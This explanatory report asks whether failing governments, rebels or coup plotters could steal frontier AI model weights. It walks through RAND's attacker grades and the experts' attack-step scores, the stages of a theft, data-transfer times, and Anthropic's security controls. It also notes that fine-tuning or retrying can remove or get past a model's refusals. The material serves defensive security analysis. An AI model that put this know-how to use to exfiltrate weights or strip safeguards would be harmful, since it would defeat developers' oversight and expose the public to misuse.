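# Whether failing regimes and insurgents could steal frontier AI model weights themselves

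## What would a stolen copy of model weights give a losing side?

The weights of an artificial-intelligence model are the numbers that training produces, and they hold the model's abilities. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design and enough computers can run the model without its maker's involvement. This makes the weights of a *frontier model*, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, worth stealing. The intelligence services of strong states are usually considered the likely thieves, but weaker parties might want the weights too. A government near collapse, a rebel movement or a group of officers planning a coup could want a leading model's help with hacking, intelligence analysis or propaganda, and could try to steal one on its own. No such group is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model, so whether one could must be inferred from the difficulty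 of the theft and from what such groups have managed in other secret operations.

A *failing regime* is a government that is losing control of its territory, armed forces or revenue and may soon fall, as Bashar al-Assad's did in Syria in December 2024. A *rebel movement* is an organised armed group that fights a government from outside the state. A *coup faction* is a group inside the state, usually in the armed or security forces, that tries to seize power. These groups differ as much in how much time they have as in strength. Regimes can take years to fail and some rebel movements fight for decades, while a coup usually succeeds or fails within days, even if the plotters have prepared for months.

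### What weights are, and what it takes to run them

A language model turns text into numbers, does an enormous amount of arithmetic on them and produces new text. The weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Developers set them by training the model on a huge number of examples, which is the expensive part of making a model. In 2024 RAND, a non-profit American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief gets the weights without paying for the training data, the computing or the research.

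Ordinary users of a closed model don't have its weights. They send requests to the company's computers, where the company can monitor them and close accounts. The company also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. If someone runs a stolen copy on their own computers, the company can no longer monitor their requests or cut off their access, and the model's refusals become easier to remove. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that people who hold the weights can remove safeguards by further training, which takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model.

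According to RAND, a thief who had the weights would need only two other things: the architecture and computing power. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit. It is a small amount of information that many employees have to know. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief might even infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model from GPT-4's time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but running one at all requires very large machines with enough memory to hold the weights.

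Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the size of their best models, so Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is only a rough guide to the hardware a stolen one would need. Its 2.8 trillion weights fill about 1.56 terabytes. The chipmaker AMD ran it on eight of its MI355X accelerators, which are specialised chips for AI arithmetic, without tuning the setup for peak performance. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Eight chips would probably be enough for a small staff of analysts or hackers, and 64 is closer to what a service with many users needs.

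Eight accelerators fit in a single large server. Even a poor government could probably afford one, and a well-funded rebel movement might be able to. A losing side would find it harder to keep the server running, because that takes steady electricity, engineers who have not fled, and a building safe from bombing. It could rent computers abroad instead, but the provider could cut off its access.

Few organizations have frontier weights. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the group's capability index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. All three companies are American and keep their best weights closed. A month earlier, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that closed models held the first four places on a different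 index and open models held the next four.

### Theft against the substitutes

A losing side can get much of what a stolen copy offers without stealing one. It can open an account with an AI company under a false identity, download an *open-weight model* (one whose maker has published the weights for anyone to use), or try *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

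| Route | Capability | Refusals, monitoring, cut-off | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | That of the model on the day of the theft, with no later improvement | Refusals removable; no monitoring; no cut-off on the thief's own computers | The theft itself, then at least one very large server |
| False account | The best model on public sale | All three apply | A subscription or a fee per use; almost no delay |
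| Open-weight model | About three months behind, and four to seven in hacking | Same as a stolen copy | Free download, then a similar server |
| Distillation | Part of the stronger model's ability | The maker can block the collecting of answers, but has no hold on the finished model | Accounts, computers for training, specialists; slower than a download |

A false account is the quickest way to get access to a frontier model. It is also cheap and needs no hardware beyond a laptop and an internet connection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a long automated attack on a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies do catch fraudulent accounts, but sometimes only after heavy use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of running 16 million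 exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). A ministry or militia would need a tiny fraction of that traffic and would probably be harder to detect.

Every request made through such an account passes through the company's computers. If a regime used one to plan an operation, an American firm could read the plans and close the account on the morning of the operation. The model might also refuse requests, although NTIA notes that users of closed models can sometimes get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts. In September 2026 US security agencies suggested that AI companies quietly alter the answers they give to users they suspect of distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* criticised this recommendation for the harm it could do to innocent customers. Nothing technical would stop a company from doing the same to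 a hostile army, and an army that relied on the answers might not notice.

Open-weight models have none of these drawbacks. The maker cannot monitor the user or take the model back, and AISI says that anyone who holds the weights can often easily reverse trained refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by repeating the attempt a few times. A free download gives the user as much control as a stolen copy and needs much the same hardware, so the case for stealing weights depends on how much more capable the closed models are.

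The most recent measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a common index. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

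Other measurements of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla got about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

The gap is wider in hacking, the ability a losing side might value most. AISI put the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, put its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned against projecting its figure forward, because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in hacking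 ability that open models might or might not repeat.

All this limits how long stolen weights stay valuable. A stolen copy does not improve by itself, and if open-weight developers keep up their present pace, a free model will match it three to seven months after the original went on sale. The thief's lead is whatever remains of that period once the stolen copy is running. A group that steals a two-month-old model and spends a month setting it up may have no lead over free models in general ability, and a lead of a few months at most in hacking.

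The lead could be longer than that, because Raschka's comparison covers only public models and the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones. Someone who stole an unreleased model would be further ahead, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure. The supply of free models could also shrink. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If Washington had imposed one and China had followed, existing copies would have stayed in circulation, but they would have started to fall further behind the frontier, making theft more rewarding.

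Distillation produces something narrower than a stolen copy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, published by AsiaOne in 2026. One university team in the review selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an open-weight model from Alibaba. A small group of engineers could attempt this, and the result would be a model with some added skills. Reuters found that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios likewise wrote in an April 2026 memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

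Still, a small model with one useful skill may be what a force in the field wants. Chinese military researchers have used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialised systems that need less computing power and run locally, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, which carried a separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. A rebel movement with a few good programmers could do something similar on a smaller scale without anyone's secret weights.

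### The advisory of September 2026

The best evidence on how well-resourced organisations acquire American AI capability comes from a public dispute between the US and Chinese governments. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

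The agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 against the models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. They alleged that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens of answers from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models. The alleged methods included fraudulent accounts, resellers and proxy services that hide where a request comes from. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) adds that premium subscriptions were allegedly bought in bulk and shared among developers. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not claim that Beijing directed them.

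China rejects the charge. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength. None of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or the other reporters it cites. Beijing had made its case more fully in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that Washington was applying a double standard. The ministry has a point about distillation, since the US agencies also accept that it has legitimate uses. Sources disagree about how much it helped. One US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while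 two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The advisory accuses the companies of querying the models millions of times, not of copying the weights. If the agencies are right, firms with large engineering teams and their own computing centres spent years on a method that yields only part of what a stolen copy would. That suggests they found it cheaper or less risky than breaking in to steal the weights.

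A successful theft of weights would probably stay secret, so its absence from a public advisory is weak evidence that none has happened. Companies that sell products abroad also have to worry about lawsuits and sanctions, but a ruler who expects to be in exile or prison soon may not. The Chinese campaigns are good evidence that easier routes exist and that capable organisations take them, but weaker evidence about what a desperate government would try.

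### How strong the motive is

A coup faction has almost no motive to steal model weights. Its members can get whatever help they want from AI through AI service accounts and downloaded models before the coup, and a theft would give them another secret to keep when discovery is most dangerous. Rebel movements have more time and more reason to want a model that no American company can switch off, but open-weight models already meet that need.

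The failing regime has the most to gain. It may have an intelligence service that could use better hacking tools at once, a data centre to run them in, and sanctions that put any foreign account at risk. Even so, stolen weights would put it some months ahead of what it could download for free, with the largest lead in hacking, and stealing them would take an operation of the kind that RAND's five grades of attacker are designed to measure. A rational minister with limited money and staff would try the free model first and steal only if it failed at something important. But ministers in collapsing governments are not always rational, and some might overrate what a secret American model could do for them.

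The regime might want a copy to sell, a motive that the comparison with free models does not weaken much. Frontier weights cost a fortune to produce and would interest a rival developer or a foreign government. A ruler short of cash, or in search of a *patron* (a foreign state that arms, funds or advises a regime or armed group), could offer them in exchange for money, weapons or a safe place to live. This is conjecture, and there is no known case of it. A foreign state with the computers and engineers to make full use of the weights also may not need the seller, because it may well have an intelligence service able to try to steal them itself.

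## How much skill, money and time does stealing frontier weights take?

No theft of frontier weights is known, so the best guide to what one would take is a scale that RAND designed to help AI companies decide how well to guard their models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacking operations into five grades of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and equipment. It pairs each grade with a *security level*, SL1 to SL5, which is the defence that should stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five grades of attacker and extends the framework from weights to the research know-how behind them.

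### The five grades of attacker

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure at the start | State resources | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None | Individual professional hackers |
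| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less skill and money but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | None | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, from hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast | Legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
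| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, built over decades | Same kinds as OC4 | The top few operations of the most capable states |

The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation, not for an organisation as a whole. A gang that launches the same attack on thousands of companies is running an OC2 operation, even if it is capable of more. The strongest states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

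For a losing side, the boundary between OC3 and OC4 matters most. RAND places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3 and many foreign intelligence agencies in OC4, which would put a rich rebel movement one level below many governments. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an August 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Nevo, the original report's lead author, called OC4 the limit of what most countries can do.

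RAND's examples do not include rebels, coup factions or governments close to collapse, so assigning them a grade takes judgement. Nevo and colleagues treat each grade's name as an illustration and its definition as authoritative. An agency whose best hackers have fled abroad may no longer be able to run an OC4 operation, even though it is still an intelligence agency.

An OC4 operation's $10 million budget is plausible only because the agency running it already owns most of what it needs. The operation takes 100 person-years of labour, which leaves $100,000 per person-year for salaries, travel, equipment and everything else. An OC3 team that works for six months puts in five person-years, so the OC4 operation does twenty times the work for ten times the money. RAND notes that once state hackers have built their tools, one more attack costs them far less than starting from nothing. It cites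 an allegation that North Korea spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on hacking, or about $400 million to $800 million. A regime that found $10 million in the central bank's vault could pay for an OC4 operation only if it already had an agency able to run one.

### What the security levels ask of a company

RAND is less confident about its highest security level, SL5, than about the two below it. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 operations and an SL4 system can likely thwart most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

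Each level is also much more expensive than the one below. At SL3 a company needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. It needs four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The security team grows from at least two dozen people at SL3 to about 100 at SL4, at least ten of whom should have first-hand experience with state hackers. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

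SL2 does not cover insiders, meaning people who misuse their legitimate access. A company at that level might stop a competent lone hacker and still lose its weights to one dishonest engineer. RAND put insiders in OC3 alongside criminal gangs because defending against either costs about the same, though they have little else in common. A group can therefore be an OC3 threat without any hacking skill if, for example, a member's cousin has legitimate access to the weights.

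Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their version of the framework as conditional. A company can use it to work out what defence it would probably need against a given attacker, but the company must decide which attackers to worry about. An attacker's analyst who knows the target's level can also use it to estimate roughly what the attacker would need.

### How the experts scored each step

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: six government national-security staff, six prominent people in the security industry, fourteen senior employees of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, the researchers compiled 38 *attack vectors*, each a single technique that brings a thief closer to the weights.

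The vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over people's credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them. The others are attacks on AI software, tapping of data or networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and blackmail. The researchers usually kept a vector only if they found a real case of its use. They made exceptions where most of the experts who commented thought a new technique would probably work, or where several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

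The experts then estimated the chance that one operation of each grade would succeed with each vector against a hypothetical average technology company with SL1 defences. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points. A step counts as a success if it helps the thief towards the weights, even if other steps must follow. The table shows some of the scores.

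| Step | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day (a software flaw its maker has not yet found or fixed) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee or winning one over | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no internet connection | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
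| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Across all 38 vectors, an OC2 operation scores 4 or 5 on two, an OC3 operation on 13, an OC4 operation on 18 and an OC5 operation on 29. So against a weakly defended company, ten experienced criminals are much closer to an intelligence agency than to a lone professional. They can probably deceive someone, find a flaw or compromise a supplier, though less reliably than an agency can.

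The agency's advantage is clearer in the attacks that the gang can hardly carry out at all. Nevo and colleagues judge eight attack vectors probably infeasible below OC4. (A ninth, military takeover, becomes feasible only at OC5.) Five of the eight depend on people or physical access: placing an agent in a job, putting pressure on the whole organisation, getting past building security, breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, and armed break-in. A state's advantage over criminals therefore comes partly from having officers and agents who can work near the target. A failing regime in Africa or the Middle East would probably have trouble using that advantage, because the companies with the best models are in the United States.

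"Infeasible" is a strong word for a score of 1, which covers any chance of success up to one in five. A desperate government might try a step that works one time in six, even though those odds are a poor basis for a plan.

### What the scores leave open

The biggest limitation of the scores is that they rate single steps rather than whole thefts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that real campaigns chain together several techniques from different categories, and the experts did not score whole chains. A thief's chance of success depends heavily on which steps the defence forces them to take. Suppose a theft requires four steps in a row, and success at one does not affect the odds of the next. If each step has a 40 percent chance, the top of the band for a score of 2, the whole theft has a 2.6 percent chance. If each has an 80 percent chance, the top of the band for a score of 4, the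 whole theft has a 41 percent chance. An OC3 team has both kinds of step on its list, so the scores alone can support very different forecasts of its success.

The scores may also overstate the attackers' abilities. They describe the most capable member of each grade, which for OC3 may be a famous criminal group on one vector and a senior researcher on another. A single rebel movement is unlikely to match both. The scores assume that the victim has SL1 defences, which RAND considers adequate against only the most trivial attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already take the kind of measures that the lower security levels require, which would make them harder targets than the experts assumed.

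The estimates may also be too low. RAND expects capable attackers to have techniques unknown to outside experts, and several of its interviewees said that most of the strongest states' attacks they knew of had never become public. This is a reason to raise the estimates for OC4 and OC5, but it hardly changes the estimate for a militia. The scores date from 2024, and their age matters at every grade. The researchers marked seven attack vectors, including deceiving employees and cracking passwords, as liable to change very quickly, and AI hacking tools have improved a great deal since then.

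The numbers are less certain than they look. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. The researchers settled on what they call a "center of mass" of opinion and threw out claims that contradicted known cases.

Experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about OC4 and OC5. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that this is because companies see tens of thousands of attacks a year from OC1 and OC2, fewer from OC3 but still enough to learn from, and very few from OC4 and OC5. Some of the experts he consulted thought standard industry practice would stop even the strongest states, while others thought nothing physically possible would. Nevo thinks known breaches refute the first view, and he considers the second somewhat overstated because states are known to have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

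Experts mostly agree on the estimates that apply to a rebel movement or a coup faction. The estimates are most uncertain for a regime that still has a working intelligence service, and for any foreign service that might help it.

### From the first break-in to a finished copy

A theft by hacking has four stages. The thief gets into the company's network, moves through it to the machines that hold the weights, copies the weights, and sends the copy out. The thief has to go unnoticed at every stage, or at least avoid being stopped.

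Getting in is usually the easiest stage, because a large company has thousands of possible entrances and the thief needs only one. The breach of the password-manager company LastPass, one of RAND's examples, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Thieves can also get in through suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers corrupted the updates of a program that companies use to manage their networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the bad update, including several US government departments. Investigators attribute the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

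Much of the labour went into the individual intrusions. According to Nevo, the hackers picked more than 200 of those organisations and steered each intrusion by hand. They had first tested their software for months inside SolarWinds' own network. A group of ten could perhaps have managed a few victims. Someone who wants model weights has only a few companies to attack, so a small team is at less of a disadvantage than the comparison of headcounts suggests.

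Reaching the weights is harder, especially when a company has extra layers of defence. An intruder on an employee's laptop can do only what that employee is allowed to do. RAND recommends that at SL3 no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that any change to sensitive code should need two people's approval. An attacker with one or two zero-days may get through the first layer and be stuck at the second. One with 50 or 100, Nevo says, can expect to have a flaw for most of the products that a company uses. States can build up stocks of that size by means that gangs lack. Chinese rules, for example, oblige researchers to report the flaws they find to the government, which, Nevo says, passes them to its hackers. A failing regime could impose the same rule, but it would gain little unless it had good researchers at home.

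The weights are only as secure as their least protected copy, because a thief needs to steal only one. A company may hold copies for training, research, staff use and serving customers, and sometimes another organisation runs a copy on its own machines. The experts scored finding a less secure copy at 3 for OC3 and 5 for OC4, one of the larger differences between the two grades.

At the third stage, a well-run company prevents even authorised users from reading the weights they work with. A researcher can send the model a question and get an answer, or run an approved experiment, but no command returns the file. An intruder who has taken over the researcher's account faces the same restriction and has to break or bypass the interface. RAND noted in 2024 that many common research practices did not meet this standard, because popular tools for debugging and for studying models gave full access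 to the weights.

The thief then has to get the file out of the building, and its size becomes the main problem. An employee can carry a trade secret out in their head, but nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable ideas in AI are small enough to leak in a phone call, which makes them harder to guard than weights.

### How long the copying takes

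A two-terabyte model, somewhat larger than Kimi K3, contains 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 44 hours over a connection that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second, and about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

Home connections in rich countries ordinarily reach 100 megabits per second, and a data centre can send much more. A thief would accept a slower rate to hide the copy in normal traffic, or because the company had limited what the machines can send. The same theft may therefore take a weekend or half a year, depending on how closely the company watches its outgoing data.

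A strong intelligence service could possibly spend six months stealing the weights without being caught. The SolarWinds hackers had about 14 months of undetected access. But after six months a free open-weight model might well be as good as the stolen one, so the copy might not be worth much. A coup faction would have won or lost long before the theft was finished.

A thief can shorten the transfer by taking less data. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work decently with 4, so a thief may need only a quarter of the data. RAND notes that many large models consist of separate parts, only some of which process any given word, and that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous abilities. If both savings applied in full, the slow transfer would fall from 185 days to about 12, and the fast one from 44 hours to under three. That is close to a best case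 for the thief. Kimi K3 already uses fewer than 5 bits per weight, so reducing a model like that to 4 bits would save little, and a quarter of a model may be much worse than the whole.

RAND allows for these savings in its limits for defenders, and suggests that companies treat a model's useful size as a tenth of its real size or less. At SL4, the hardware around the weights should let out no more than about 5 percent of their size per year across all connections. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years and a tenth of it would take two. By either point, the model would have lost its value and the regime would probably have fallen.

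RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be both ineffective and crippling. A company that sells answers to millions of people has to send a lot of data out of its data centres every second, although text takes up far less space than weights.

Secrecy is the one requirement that may be easier for a losing side to meet than for a great power. A strong intelligence service wants to stay hidden for years so that it can come back and use the same flaws elsewhere. A regime a few months from collapse only has to stay hidden until the whole file has arrived, because the company cannot take the copy back. It can use its best zero-day at once, even if the theft is discovered a week later. That saves some skill and patience, but the transfer still takes hours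 or days, and a company that notices it in that time can cut the connection.

### Why trying again helps less than it seems to

A group facing long odds could also try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 0.82, which leaves an 18 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The group would need 35 attempts to get better than even odds. The 2 percent figure is illustrative. It is close to the result for four steps with a 40 percent chance of success each, but nobody has measured the real figure.

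A losing side rarely gets to make ten attempts. If each attempt occupied an OC3 team for three months, ten in a row would take two and a half years. Making all ten at once would take ten teams, or 100 professionals, which is the headcount of an OC4 operation.

The attempts would also not be independent, because the same people would be using the same tools against the same few companies. Suppose the 2 percent means there is one chance in 50 that the company has made a mistake this group can exploit, and that otherwise the group cannot get in at all. Then the tenth attempt fails for the same reason as the first, and the total chance stays at 2 percent. Failed attempts also warn the company, which may fix the weakness and tell its competitors. But hackers learn from failure, and companies keep changing their systems and making new mistakes. For one group, the true figure is probably between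 2 percent and the 18 percent that ten independent attempts would give, and nearer 2 percent if the company notices the early attempts.

The company faces every group at once, so its overall risk is higher than the risk from any one group. If ten separate groups in ten countries each tried once with a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft could be close to 18 percent. RAND gives the same warning about its scores. Collapsing governments are therefore worth guarding against in general, even though any one of them can be unlikely to succeed.

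### Five questions for judging a group

RAND combines several different strengths into one scale and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The scale is likely to fit groups under pressure badly, because they lose some strengths before others. It is more useful to consider each part of the definition separately by asking five questions.

1. **People.** How many experienced professionals can the group assign to this one operation? Ten is the mark for OC3 and 100 for OC4, and the hundred must include people who can recruit spies and work on the ground. Ordinary soldiers and policemen do not count, and neither do hackers who are about to leave the country.
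2. **Time.** Can the group keep the team working for several months, or for a year? The clock starts with the first research on the target and stops when the copy is complete. The group also has to survive for some time afterwards if it wants to use the model.
3. **Money.** Can it spend $1 million or $10 million on this operation, in a form that people abroad will accept? A treasury full of a collapsing currency may not pass, and the army will want its wages from the same account.
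4. **Infrastructure.** Does it already have the servers, tools, stolen credentials and zero-days that an operation at that grade takes for granted? This is the part most likely to have cost years of earlier investment.
5. **State resources.** Can it protect its hackers from arrest and intercept communications, and does either power reach as far as the target? A government that controls its own telephone network can listen to its citizens, but that tells it little about traffic inside an American data centre. Its hold over an engineer's relatives at home may reach further.

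Attackers can make up for some shortages, but rarely for a lack of time. Money can pay for outside hackers and rented servers, and an insider can save months of work on the first two stages. A ministry with legal cover, wiretaps and $10 million could mount an OC3 operation at most if it had only six good hackers and three months before the capital fell.

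## How well are the weights guarded now, and what has already been taken?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remain highly vulnerable to government hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminal gangs and other OC3 attackers. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which is well below what they would need against a state like China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

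The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objects that RAND carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint, but the ratings could be too high as well as too low, because outside reviewers can miss weaknesses the company hasn't noticed as well as defences it hasn't disclosed. The story covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google DeepMind.

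Better security would slow the companies down. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) lists Rosen's remedies, which include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information. Each of these gets in the way of researchers trying to build the next model before a competitor does. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more and that the government should make them.

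### The thieves Anthropic plans for

Anthropic designed the protections for its weights to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic puts "sophisticated insiders" and state hackers with new chains of zero-days outside the scope of those protections, and says no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

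Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It is easily confused with RAND's SL3, which is aimed at similar attackers. Anthropic wrote ASL-3 itself and decides whether it has met it, so a company can be at ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

The previous report, from February, has a more exact list of the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out. Anthropic named three groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack techniques or by compromising an insider
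- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks with zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights

A failing regime's intelligence service would belong to the first group if it specifically targeted Anthropic. The wording sets no minimum level of skill, so it covers a small, demoralised agency as well as China's best hackers. Anthropic is only declining to promise that its defences will hold against states, and a weak agency might still fail to get in. It would face the same defences as any other attacker, and a control that stops a criminal gang will usually stop a government team of the same ability.

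Anthropic's protections are meant to stop most non-state attackers, including a rebel movement that works alone. If a foreign state gave the movement money, tools and trained hackers, the movement might count as one of the ten or so exceptions, which Anthropic did not name.

ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders could cover many people. In a footnote, Anthropic defined them as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic also serves its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of the people who could reach a copy may work for other companies. RAND counts a dishonest engineer of this kind as OC3, so ASL-3 leaves out one of the attackers that SL3 should stop, which may be part of what Rosen had in mind.

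### Ten controls and the limit on outgoing data

Anthropic listed ten security controls in February, and the August report has the same ten. They cover every stage of a theft.

| Stage of the theft | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|
| Getting in | Employees' devices run only approved software; staff log in with physical security keys, which a fake login page cannot copy |
| Reaching the weights | Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights; barriers separate more and less sensitive networks; powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour; stolen credentials do not work from unapproved locations |
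| Copying the weights | A second employee must approve access; technical controls block copying to storage outside the company's perimeter |
| Sending the copy out | Network limits slow the transfer of data out of sensitive systems |
| All stages | Central logs feed automated checks for unusual behaviour |

The controls on stolen credentials are probably the hardest for a small team to get around. Many criminal intrusions start with a password typed into a fake page. Here the thief would also need the physical key, an approved laptop and a connection from an approved place, and would lose access to the most powerful accounts within an hour. An OC3 team would do better to take over an employee's working computer and act from there. The rule requiring a second person's approval is meant for that case, and the team would have to deceive or compromise that person too.

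The limit on outgoing data applies most directly to weights, since few other secrets are so large. Anthropic claims only that the limit makes a big transfer slower and easier to detect, and its published list of controls doesn't include the number needed to work out how much slower. RAND suggests a ceiling for SL4 of 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits a second, roughly half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. A limit of 100 megabits a second would let out 4,000 times as much data.

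A company could make a theft pointless with a data transfer limit higher than RAND's ceiling. At 1 megabit a second, free models would probably catch up with the stolen one before the thief finished copying it, provided that the limit covered every route out of the building and the thief wanted the whole file. If a tenth of the file is worth having, as RAND advises companies to assume, the limit would have to be about 100 kilobits a second.

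Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in the August report, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that readers cannot tell which six. Hiding the caveats is sensible because a list of exceptions would help a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the exceptions are minor. Two-person approval, for example, is a strong defence when it covers every copy of the weights, but exempting a busy research team may make it a weak one.

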